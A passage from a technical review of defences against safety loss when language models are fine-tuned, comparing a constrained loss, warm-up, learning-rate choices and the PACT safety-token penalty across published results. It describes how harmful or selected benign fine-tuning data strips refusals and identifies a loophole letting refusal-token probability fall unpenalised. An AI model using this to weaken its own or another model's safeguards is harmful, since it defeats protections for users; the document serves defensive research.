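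The constrained loss barely helped on summaries in this test, raising the safe rate from 69.1% to 69.7%, which is two more requests out of 330. The appendix to *LookAhead Tuning* lists the same learning rate, batch size and AdamW settings that Qi and colleagues used, but it doesn't mention warm-up. The result is also close to that of Qi and colleagues' run without warm-up, where the loss lowered the attack success rate by only 0.3 points. The re-run therefore probably left out warm-up, in which case it did not test the defence as designed.

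The same omission may exaggerate the benefit of the previews. In Qi and colleagues' tests, standard fine-tuning on summaries with warm-up had an ASR of 3.8%, or a safe rate of 96.2%. The virtual preview reached 96.7%. The two studies sampled responses differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they leave open whether a preview adds much to a run that already has a warm-up.

Testing with forced openings reveals damage that ordinary requests do not. After standard fine-tuning on mathematics, the model still responded safely to 96.7% of ordinary requests, but its safe rate after three forced tokens had fallen from 90.3% to 47.0%. Neither preview recovered more than about a third of this loss. A provider that checks only ordinary requests could conclude that mathematics data is harmless even though fine-tuning on it has made the model much easier to manipulate. Nobody has reported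 whether warm-up prevents this damage.

### When harmless data does little damage

Some models hardly lose any safety on harmless data, even with the standard loss. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* includes a run in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to classify news by topic from a dataset with no harmful examples. The ASR barely moved:

| Test requests | Before | Standard | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
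| StrongREJECT | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| HarmBench | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

Here, the constrained loss had no damage to safety to prevent. When 5% of the same dataset was harmful, standard fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 73.2% on StrongREJECT and 93.0% on HarmBench. For this model and task, the harmful examples caused nearly all the damage.

Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was similarly robust. In Qi and colleagues' tests, its ASR rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9% after standard fine-tuning without warm-up on the three harmless datasets. The constrained loss gave similar rates of 1.7% to 2.4%.

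One explanation is that these models had less to learn at the opening tokens. Before fine-tuning, Qwen already classified 83% of the news items correctly, and Gemma's queries scored 88.0, compared with 14.9 for Llama-2's, so both models may already have been opening their answers in roughly the right way. The training settings are another possible explanation, because Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's and the Qwen run used LoRA.

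### Learning rate and other settings

Several newer studies suggest that training settings account for much of the damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the number of batches that contribute to each update. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more batches per update generally reduced the ASR. The researchers trained the slower-learning models for longer to check that they weren't safer merely because they had learned less. This table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings they found.

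| Model and training data | ASR, ordinary settings | ASR, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, identity shifting | 45.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% |

Dolly and Alpaca are general collections of instructions and answers. On Dolly, the better settings also slightly improved Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The main Llama-2 figures come from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so responses that refuse and then comply could be counted as safe. With the better settings, the Qwen and Phi models still had attack success rates well above 10%.

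The dataset mattered too. Llama-2 had an ASR of 0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, and 0.19% after training on 50,000.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in the weights as a whole and give the opening tokens no special role. When they added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, its refusals disappeared at a noise level that only slightly reduced its general usefulness. Any large change to the weights might therefore weaken refusals before it harms other abilities. This fits the finding that warm-up and low learning rates help, but it doesn't easily explain why previewing a few opening tokens also works. It may be that refusals are fragile in general and that learning new openings disturbs them especially directly.

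They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ_t,

where θ_t is the current set of weights. With η at 0.25, this lowered the ASR on Dolly to 2.7%. They attribute the improvement to knowledge retained from the original model, but the formula doesn't support this. The original weights' share of the average falls by three quarters at every step, to about one millionth after ten steps. If the software continues training from the averaged weights, the formula simply makes each step a quarter smaller, which would be another way of lowering the learning rate.

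However, a low learning rate can reduce task accuracy. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven harmless tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate damaged safety considerably more on most tasks, but it also usually gave better task accuracy. A customer who tunes the learning rate only for accuracy could therefore make the model less safe without noticing.

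At the higher learning rate, the average ASR over the seven tasks was 20.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 19.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 78.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Much of Mistral's ASR predates the fine-tuning. On DirectHarm4, one of the three benchmarks in the average, the original Mistral model already had an ASR of 65.5%, compared with 12.8% for the original Llama 3 and 9.5% for the original Qwen. Mistral also became substantially less safe at the lower learning rate, so a low learning rate may not be enough to keep a model with weak refusals safe.

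The results also show that no task is reliably safe. School mathematics did the least damage to Llama-2 in the tests by Qi and colleagues, but it left Llama 3 with an ASR of 31.0%, the highest of the seven tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that the ASR of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B rose after harmless training on mathematics, film reviews and code, and rose further when the data included harmful examples.

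Adding safety examples to the customer's data can make the model more or less safe, depending on the examples. When Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples, random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama 3's average ASR from 20.2% to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%, probably because many of BeaverTails' answers weren't clear refusals. Warm-up and a lower learning rate avoid this risk because they don't depend on the quality of extra data.

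The choice of optimiser may matter too, although the evidence doesn't yet concern refusals. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning forgets less of a model's earlier knowledge, for the same amount of new learning, when it uses the same optimiser as the original training. With a well-chosen learning rate, it could outperform LoRA on both learning and forgetting. On Dolly, Kim and colleagues found an ASR of 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning, but careful tuning reduced the latter to 4.6%.

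### Stronger protection at the start

The constrained loss is weakest in the first steps, when harmless data does most of its damage. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) designed a penalty that is instead strongest in those steps. It uses the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening this direction in the activations makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

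This direction drifted in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 during ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversation. The largest shift came early, often within the first pass. Du and colleagues therefore penalise changes along the direction strongly at the start and then return to standard fine-tuning. Keeping the strong penalty throughout made the model even safer but reduced task performance. Their measurements cover whole passes over the data, so they can't confirm that the damage happens within ten steps, but they support concentrating protection at the start of training.

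The constrained loss could still be useful when someone chooses harmless data to weaken refusals. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected unusual examples from Dolly and found that the damage to safety peaked with only about 50 to 100 of them. The damage also increased with the learning rate, levelling off above 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the researchers suggest a lower rate as a simple defence. Like the identity-shifting data, such a small file looks innocent and allows only a short run. Neither warm-up nor the constrained loss was enough alone for the identity-shifting data, and nobody has yet tested the two together on examples selected this way.

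## How much task performance does the constraint cost?

Customers fine-tune a model to improve it at a task, so a defence that blocks the improvement is of little use. On most tasks, the constrained loss lowered the score by a few points or not at all. But in some runs on school mathematics, it cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning or left the model far worse than standard fine-tuning did.

Most of the evidence comes from studies that also measured safety. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds more results, using the constrained loss as a baseline for its own defence, which acts on the model's attention patterns.

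The table gives accuracy for mathematics, film review sentiment (positive or negative) and news topics (four categories), and ROUGE-1 for summaries and queries. For these runs, Qi and colleagues and *LookAhead Tuning* used harmless data, while *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* and Liu and colleagues mixed in 10% harmful examples. The "Before" column gives the original model's score where there is one, and the changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

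| Study | Model | Task | Before | Standard | Constrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | −1.6 |
| | | Queries | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | −0.6 |
| | | Mathematics | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | −4.3 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B | Summaries | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | +0.4 |
| | | Queries | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | −0.6 |
| | | Mathematics | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | +0.3 |
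| *LookAhead Tuning* | Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 25.1 | 52.7 | 50.1 | −2.7 |
| | | Mathematics | 26.7 | 42.9 | 35.6 | −7.4 |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.6 | 81.7 | 56.0 | −25.7 |
| | | Film reviews | 87.2 | 95.9 | 92.3 | −3.6 |
| | | News topics | 83.2 | 89.9 | 89.3 | −0.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.4 | 75.6 | 77.6 | +2.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | 42.8 | 46.4 | 43.7 | −2.7 |
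| | Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 73.5 | 75.7 | 78.6 | +2.9 |
| *Shape it Up!* | Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics, 5% harmful | – | 33.0 | 12.4 | −20.6 |
| | | Mathematics, harmful and safe data | – | 35.0 | 8.0 | −27.0 |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, 5% harmful | – | 74.7 | 72.5 | −2.2 |
| | | Mathematics, 1% harmful | – | 73.8 | 71.8 | −2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | – | 64.7 | 67.6 | +2.9 |
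| | | Film reviews | – | 94.5 | 87.8 | −6.7 |
| | | News topics | – | 90.3 | 84.1 | −6.2 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | – | 77.0 | 81.7 | +4.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | – | 90.7 | 90.2 | −0.5 |

The same drop can matter more or less depending on how much the model had to gain, so it helps to calculate

share of the gain kept = (constrained − before) / (standard − before).

In the original study, Llama-2 kept 99% of its gain on queries, 94% on summaries and 73% on mathematics. Gemma kept essentially all of its gain on all three tasks. Qi and colleagues describe task performance under the two losses as comparable, which is fair for five of the six results but understates Llama-2's drop in mathematics.

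The constrained loss does lower mathematics scores. Warm-up doesn't explain the drop, because Llama-2 scored 41.6% with the standard loss plus warm-up and 37.2% with the constrained loss alone. The gap was similar for the version of Llama-2 with deeper refusals, which scored 41.2% with the standard loss and 36.9% with the constrained loss when both runs used warm-up. When *LookAhead Tuning* re-ran the experiment, the model kept only 55% of its gain.

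Some newer models did better at mathematics with the constrained loss than with the standard one. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B solved about 73% of the problems before fine-tuning, and standard fine-tuning added only about 2 points, so the constraint had little improvement to block. A difference of 2 or 3 points in a single run could also be due to chance. But Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with five proportions of harmful data, from none to 20%, and the constrained loss gave a higher score each time, averaging 69.1% against 65.6% for the standard loss.

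One possible reason is that the mathematics dataset contains short, human-written solutions, and a capable model may do worse copying them than working through a problem at its own length. The constrained loss would then help by preserving more of the model's own approach, although nobody has compared the models' solutions.

### How the loss slows the learning of a task

The constrained loss protects refusals by making unlikely openings slow to learn, which can also hinder learning a harmless task. Suppose a task's answers begin with a token that has probability 0.01 under the aligned model and needs to reach 0.9. When it reaches 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities is 90, so the gradient weight is 2/(1 + 90^0.5) ≈ 0.19 at β = 0.5, or 2/(1 + 90²) ≈ 0.0002 at β = 2.

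Now suppose the answer is a classification label whose probability starts at 0.3. That probability only has to triple, and the weight ends at 0.73 or 0.20. The last two columns below use the earlier simplified estimate to show how many times as many steps each rise takes as it would with cross-entropy.

| Rise in probability | Final weight, β = 0.5 | Final weight, β = 2 | Steps, β = 0.5 | Steps, β = 2 |
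|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 2.4 times | 450 times |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

The published schedule uses β = 0.5 for the first token, so an unusual first token takes about two and a half times as long to learn. A run of several hundred steps is long enough for this. The query results for Llama-2 are consistent with that. Its starting score of 14.9 suggests that the original model surrounded its queries with other text. After constrained training the score was 98.5, so nearly all of that text had gone, and the model must have learned to start directly with the query.

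An unusual token in positions 2 to 5 is much harder to learn, because β is 2 there. Making it likely through its own gradient would take 450 times the usual number of steps, so this will practically never happen. The model can still learn the token indirectly through the other tokens, but a customer can't count on that.

The constraint also slightly slows learning on later tokens. At β = 0.1, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 takes only 1.1 times as many steps, but a worked solution contains many tokens, and one mistake can spoil the answer. When Qi and colleagues used 0.1 at every position, Llama-2's mathematics accuracy was 2.3 points below standard fine-tuning, about half of the 4.3 points it lost under the published schedule. These are small differences between single settings, but they suggest that the strict constraint on the opening isn't the only cause of the lost accuracy.

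If slower learning accounts for part of the lost accuracy, training longer or using a higher learning rate, like the one Xie and colleagues needed, might recover some of it. A provider would have to measure safety again after either change.

### Why one-word answers can lose less than arithmetic

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* found that constrained training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 25.7 points on mathematics, but by only 3.6 on film reviews and 0.6 on news topics. If the loss depended on position alone, classification should lose more accuracy than mathematics, because a film review's label is usually a single word and falls entirely within the strongly constrained positions, whereas only the first few words of a mathematics solution do.

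One explanation is that Qwen probably gave the right label a high probability in most cases before fine-tuning, since it already classified 87% of the reviews and 83% of the news items correctly. A label that starts at a probability of 0.8 can rise by a factor of only 1.25, so its weight at β = 0.5 never falls below 0.94. The constraint would then hold back learning mainly on the items Qwen used to get wrong. This fits the results, in which Qwen kept 59% of its gain on film reviews and 91% on news topics.

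That explains why classification lost little, but not why mathematics lost so much. The second explanation is a mismatch between the opening the model keeps and the continuation it learns. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the example's own earlier tokens. If a solution begins "Natalia sold half as many", the model learns what comes after those words. When a user asks a question, the model has to write its own opening. If the constraint has preserved an old one, such as "To find the total number", the model must continue from words that the training solutions never used.

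The model may then continue in its old style, as if it had not been fine-tuned. This would explain why Qwen's constrained score of 56.0% is almost identical to its original 56.6%. Or the model may mix the two styles and make errors. A one-word label avoids both problems because almost nothing follows the first tokens.

*LookAhead Tuning* offers some indirect support for the mismatch explanation. Its virtual preview puts the same phrase at the start of every training answer, so the model learns the solutions as continuations of an opening it can easily produce. Mathematics accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with standard fine-tuning, while the constrained loss lowered it by 7.4 points. But the preview also leaves the later tokens at full gradient weight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of slower learning.

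The results of An and colleagues are harder to explain by a mismatch between the model's usual opening and the dataset's solutions. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but the constrained loss reduced performance by only about 2 points. A mismatch should affect both studies, so differences in the prompt, training settings or answer extraction must matter a good deal. A 25-point gain from standard fine-tuning may also come partly from learning the expected answer format rather than from better arithmetic.

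Researchers could test the mismatch explanation by giving models trained with each loss the same few opening words in the style of the dataset, then letting them finish the solution, but nobody has reported such a test. If the performance gap between the models nearly closed, the constrained model would have learned the mathematics but failed to apply it after its own opening. If the gap stayed wide, slower learning of the later steps would be the better explanation.

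Liu and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Llama-3-8B. Constrained training lowered scores by 6.7 points on film reviews and 6.2 on news topics, but raised them by 2.9 on mathematics. The classification losses are too large to be chance, given test sets of 872 film reviews and 1,000 news items. So the constraint does not always hurt classification less than other tasks.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a similar problem with a baseline called DeepAlign, which may or may not be the constrained loss. DeepAlign lost accuracy on both classification tasks. The paper suggests that limiting changes to the output probabilities leaves little freedom when the output is only a few tokens long.

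The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps, making five passes over 1,000 examples with ten examples per step. The runs in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* took about 7,500 steps. A constraint that slows learning by a factor of two or three could leave a model undertrained after the shorter run and hardly affect the longer one. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the studies also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and only *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used LoRA.

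The original model's usual response format may also matter. If Llama 3 tends to answer "The sentiment of this review is positive", the bare label "positive" is an unlikely first token. The model must also learn to stop after the label. The end-of-response token then falls in position 2 or 3, where β is 2, and it has a low probability if the original model usually adds an explanation.

The constrained loss was a poor trade for the customer. It reduced accuracy by more than 6 points on each task, while the share of unsafe answers to BeaverTails requests fell only from 34.2% to 29.3% on the film-review run and from 31.0% to 29.2% on the news run.

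The results suggest that the drop in task performance depends less on where the answer appears in the response than on how unlikely the response's opening tokens are under the aligned model, and on whether training is long enough for the model to learn them anyway. Before training, a provider can check which datasets conflict with the aligned model's usual openings by averaging its stored probabilities for the tokens at each of the first five positions. None of these studies reports those averages.

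### When general knowledge falls as well

*Shape it Up!* reports the most damaging results. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 12.4% of the mathematics problems after constrained training on data with 5% harmful examples. The researchers also tested the model on two other sets of questions. The original model scored 47.5% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and 59.1% on ARC-Challenge, which has difficult school science questions.

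| Training data | MMLU: standard | MMLU: constrained | ARC-Challenge: standard | ARC-Challenge: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 47.2 | 46.5 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics, 5% harmful | 45.4 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, harmful and safe data | 45.6 | 36.7 | 55.8 | 35.5 |

The researchers say the mathematics results are poor because the heavy constraint on the first few tokens hinders learning. But a model that merely failed to learn should have stayed near its original score. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* measured that score as 42.8% for the same model, more than three times the 12.4%. The tests differ in that *Shape it Up!* puts eight worked examples in each prompt, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Slow learning also doesn't explain why the model answered fewer science questions.

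A learning rate carried over from the much larger Llama-2 would explain both. It was already a suspected cause of these runs' loss of safety. Liu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate on Llama-3-8B from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ cut mathematics accuracy from 64.7% to 8.7% with the standard loss and from 67.6% to 6.2% with the constrained one. The constrained loss therefore did not protect against steps that were too large.

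The run on harmful examples alone did little damage to general knowledge, probably because it was much shorter, with 100 examples compared to several thousand in the mathematics dataset. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* trained the same small model on mathematics with LoRA, and the constrained loss lowered its score by only 2.7 points. The 12.4% is thus better evidence of what can happen when a provider reuses settings from another model than of the loss's usual effect on performance.

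### Style, format and fixed phrases

The benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is right, but customers often fine-tune a model to change how it writes. Under the typical scoring rules described in *Antibody* (2026), which evaluates a different defence on several of the same tasks, a classification is correct if the response matches the right label, and a mathematics solution is correct if its final answer is right. The constrained loss makes a model more likely to keep, for example, a cheerful introduction that the customer wanted to remove, but a solution that opens this way could still get full marks.

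ROUGE-1 penalises extra words in a summary or query, but it is a poor measure of whether a query works. Common versions ignore punctuation, so a query for staff with "age < 30" would get a perfect score even if the reference has "age > 30". The drop of 0.6 points on queries could mean a few broken queries or none. Running the queries on a database would show which.

None of the tasks requires a fixed opening phrase of several words, where the constraint should reduce performance most. Suppose a company wants every reply to begin "Thank you for contacting", but the aligned model gives "contacting" a probability of only 0.05 after the first three words because "your" or "reaching" is more likely. Raising this probability to 0.9 at β = 2 takes about 28 times as many steps as with cross-entropy. The model might learn to thank customers but still not use the company's wording.

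A wrong opening may be only a nuisance in ordinary correspondence, but it is more serious when other software reads the response. If the response must be a data record that starts with a bracket and an exact field name, one wrong token there can make the whole record unreadable. Average accuracy on school mathematics does not measure this kind of failure.

The company can reduce this performance loss by having its software add a fixed phrase, so the model doesn't have to learn it. The company can also ask for the phrase or format in every prompt, during both training and use. If the aligned model follows the instruction, it already gives the right opening a high probability, so the constraint has little learning left to slow. No published run tests how much accuracy or consistency this recovers.

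The scores in the table also don't measure open-ended writing, so they can miss changes in tone or helpfulness. *Antibody* includes a test in which GPT-4 compares 105 of the model's responses with reference responses and picks the better one in each pair. A test like this could detect those changes.

Some customers also want to change the model's refusals. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to answer legitimate questions about drug overdoses that it currently refuses. The example answers would replace "I cannot" with medical information. The constrained loss would resist this change just as it resists harmful training, because its formula does not account for whether a refusal was justified.

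## Is it enough to constrain only the words used in refusals?

The constrained loss slows the learning of any unlikely opening, whether it is "Sure" in an answer to a harmful request or a greeting that the customer wants. Two methods from 2026 are designed to avoid this by constraining only safety tokens, the few tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", that an aligned model tends to use when it refuses. All others can change freely, even at the start of a response. Both methods preserved refusals well in their own tests, but it is less clear whether the choice of words was the reason. In one study, constraining random words also helped, and in the other, the largest improvement came from a different component of the method.

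### How PACT chooses its tokens

The first method is PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. To find the safety tokens, the researchers let the aligned model answer a set of harmful questions. They then feed each answer to both the aligned model and its base version and compare the probabilities that the two models give to every vocabulary item v at every position t:

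Δ_t(v) = p_aligned(v) − p_base(v).

The score d(v) averages this gap over all positions and answers, and the 50 highest-scoring tokens become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

Because the average covers whole responses, a token can score highly from one large gap at the opening or many smaller gaps later. This may be why the comma and "or" are on the list, since refusals often name several things the model won't do. The researchers repeat the procedure for each model. Gemma-2-9B's top ten includes an asterisk, and Llama-3.1-8B's includes the marker that ends a response, perhaps because refusals are short.

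To test whether these tokens affect safety, the researchers changed the tokens' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They used the Qwen2.5-7B base model and requests from JailbreakBench. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any unchanged token by about 148, and setting the logit to −10⁹ prevents the model from choosing it.

| Change at every step | ASR, 50 safety tokens | ASR, 50 random tokens |
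|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Rule the tokens out | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Boosting the safety tokens stopped nearly all harmful responses, much as forcing a refusal phrase did in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. But a model pushed this hard towards fifty tokens may write nonsense, which a judge would probably label safe. The researchers report no check of the text's quality. The random tokens are also a weak control, because most tokens in a vocabulary of about 150,000 are rare. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if they boosted fifty other tokens as common as the safety tokens.

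Ruling the tokens out had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to avoid a harmful response. But the effect may be larger than it looks. If the ASR also counts JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, as seems likely from the paper's other results, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from about 67% to 83%, and about half of the safe responses disappeared. An aligned model would have been a better subject for this part of the test, because its refusals are the ones fine-tuning removes.

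Harmful fine-tuning makes the tokens used in refusals less likely. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the most probable first token on harmful requests. Before training, it was "I" for every request on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" almost completely replaced "I" within 10 to 15 training steps on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 on Llama-2.

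### What PACT adds to the loss

PACT keeps ordinary cross-entropy and adds a KL penalty on the safety tokens at every response position. For the target, it takes the aligned model's probability a_t(v) for each safety token, multiplies it by the token's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

q_t(v) = a_t(v) · d(v) / Σ_u a_t(u) · d(u),

where the sum runs over the 50 safety tokens. The full loss is

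L = cross-entropy + λ · (average over positions of D_KL(q_t ‖ p̃_t)),

where p̃_t is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same 50 tokens and λ is 3.

The researchers describe this as matching the aligned model's confidence, but the formula doesn't quite do this, because the scores appear only in the target. The penalty is therefore above zero even before training starts. Suppose the aligned model gives two safety tokens equal probability, and one has three times the score of the other. The target is then 75% to 25%, which pushes the model towards the more typical refusal word. This could make a model refuse more than it did originally, including when it shouldn't.

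PACT's second component changes the reference. When a training example is harmful, the frozen aligned model predicts each token from a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, which can lower its probability of refusing. PACT therefore runs the frozen model twice, once with the request and the answer so far, and once without the request.

A gate then mixes the logits from the two runs. It depends on how widely each model spreads its probability among the safety tokens. Let s be the smallest number of safety tokens that together hold 90% of the probability within the set, divided by 50. A model that strongly prefers one token has s = 0.02, and a model that needs twenty tokens to reach 90% has s = 0.4. The mixture is

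z_mix = (1 − c) · z_with request + c · z_without request, where c = σ(s_fine-tuned − s_without request).

If the fine-tuned model needs twenty tokens and the frozen model without the request needs five, c is σ(0.4 − 0.1), or about 0.57. The researchers interpret a larger gap as a sign that harmful text has disturbed the fine-tuned model, so the mixture relies more on the run without the request. But s lies between 0.02 and 1, which limits c to between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even when the two spreads are equal, as one might expect on harmless data, half the reference comes from the run without the request.

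Finally, PACT reduces this mixing later in the response. It keeps c at its full value for the first N positions, then multiplies it by e^(−(t−N)/τ) at each later position t, where τ sets how quickly c decays. The KL penalty still applies until the end of the response.

It isn't obvious why leaving out the request helps so much. The harmful answer's earlier tokens remain in both runs, and at the first position the frozen model has no information about whether the request is harmful. The researchers show that the component works, but they don't show what the frozen model predicts without the request.

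### The total probability can still fall

Depending on how PACT computes p̃_t, its KL penalty may ignore changes in the safety tokens' total probability. The researchers write that they restrict the fine-tuned model's distribution to the safety tokens, but don't say explicitly whether they rescale it to sum to 1. If they do, the penalty compares only the tokens' relative probabilities.

Suppose, leaving the scores aside, that two safety tokens can open a response:

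| First token | Aligned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| "Such" | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | 0.981 |

The total probability of the two refusal words, "I" and "Such", falls from 95% to 1.9%, but the penalty is zero because "I" is 18 times as likely as "Such" in both models.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove this in general for distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit in a fixed set changes the set's total probability but not the ratios between the probabilities within it, so a rescaled KL has zero gradient in that direction. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the same result for the KL with its two distributions swapped.

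Without rescaling, the penalty would contain an extra term, −log M, where M is the safety tokens' total probability. That term would close the loophole but do more harm by pushing the model to put three quarters of its probability on safety tokens in the middle of a mathematics solution. At a position where the training token is not a safety token, cross-entropy contributes at least −log(1 − M), and the sum −log(1 − M) − 3 log M is lowest at M = 0.75. PACT's task accuracy stayed close to that of standard fine-tuning, and its penalty stayed small on ordinary examples, so PACT almost certainly does rescale.

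The penalty can still be useful despite the loophole, because a model computes all its logits from one internal vector and can't easily lower fifty of them together without changing the rest. Khanbayov and Kurban measured this on a small Qwen3 model with 64 retained tokens. They found that the total probability's gradient had a component in the directions that the rescaled loss can't affect, and that this component was 32% as long as the full gradient. Most of the gradient therefore lay in directions where the loss could resist a change. However, their 64 tokens were the most likely ones at each position, and a fixed list of refusal words may behave differently.

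In their distillation runs without cross-entropy, the probability outside the retained set still drifted away from the larger model's, and the average gap grew from 0.028 to 0.057 over 500 steps. Adding cross-entropy reduced the final gap about fourfold. It does not help in this way during harmful fine-tuning, where it pushes down the probability of the refusal words.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* plots the safety tokens' average logits at the first four positions. They fell gradually with PACT but collapsed with cross-entropy alone. This supports the method, but it doesn't show how far the safety tokens' total probability fell, which also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

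A small change to the penalty would close the loophole. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes a "tail bucket", which treats all tokens outside the set as one extra token. With this change, the KL divergence in the example above would be about 3.6 instead of zero. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) splits the divergence into one term for the total probability on the set and another for how that probability is distributed within the set. PACT uses only the second term. Adding the first would give the total probability of refusal words a definite level to return to and would require almost no extra compute, but nobody has tested it in PACT.

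### How well PACT works

The researchers tested PACT in the same runs as the constrained loss, on ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples. The arrows in the last three columns go from the original model's ASR to the ASR after fine-tuning with PACT.

| Model and task | Task accuracy: standard → PACT | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 81.7% → 80.9% | 1.6% → 9.3% | 3.0% → 11.0% | 7.0% → 29.5% |
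| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 95.9% → 92.8% | 1.6% → 6.4% | 3.0% → 10.5% | 7.0% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9% → 89.1% | 1.6% → 5.8% | 3.0% → 9.0% | 7.0% → 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 75.6% → 75.8% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 3.0% → 0.5% | 9.5% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 46.4% → 44.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% | 3.5% → 2.5% | 16.0% → 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 75.7% → 79.8% | 0.0% → 12.1% | 1.0% → 6.5% | 0.0% → 14.5% |

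PACT had a lower ASR than the constrained loss in all of these comparisons. It also avoided the constrained loss's large drop in mathematics accuracy on Qwen. But it didn't fully restore the original safety of Qwen or Gemma, and Qwen still gave harmful answers to 29.5% of HarmBench requests after the mathematics run.

The two Llama models, by contrast, were safer on most of the benchmarks than when they started. The extra weight on typical refusal words may be the reason. If so, these models may also refuse more harmless requests, but the researchers don't report whether this happened.

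PACT also kept Qwen's HarmBench ASR low, at 11.0%, when harmful examples made up 30% of the news data. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers added persuasive jailbreak prompts, each preceded by the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you". The HarmBench ASR was 5.5%, compared with 95.0% for standard fine-tuning. This looks much better than the constrained loss's result when harmful answers followed a refusal sentence. However, the researchers describe the sentence as a prefix to prompts, so it is unclear whether the model was learning to write a refusal and then comply.

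This protection requires more computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT took 1.6 times as long as standard fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory. A provider also needs the base model in order to find the safety tokens.

### Is a selective KL better than a full one?

The researchers built PACT up one component at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, using the news data with 10% harmful examples. Each row includes all the components in the rows above it.

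| Component added | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Weights from the scores | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| Second reference, without the request | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Position decay | 89.1% | 5.75% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

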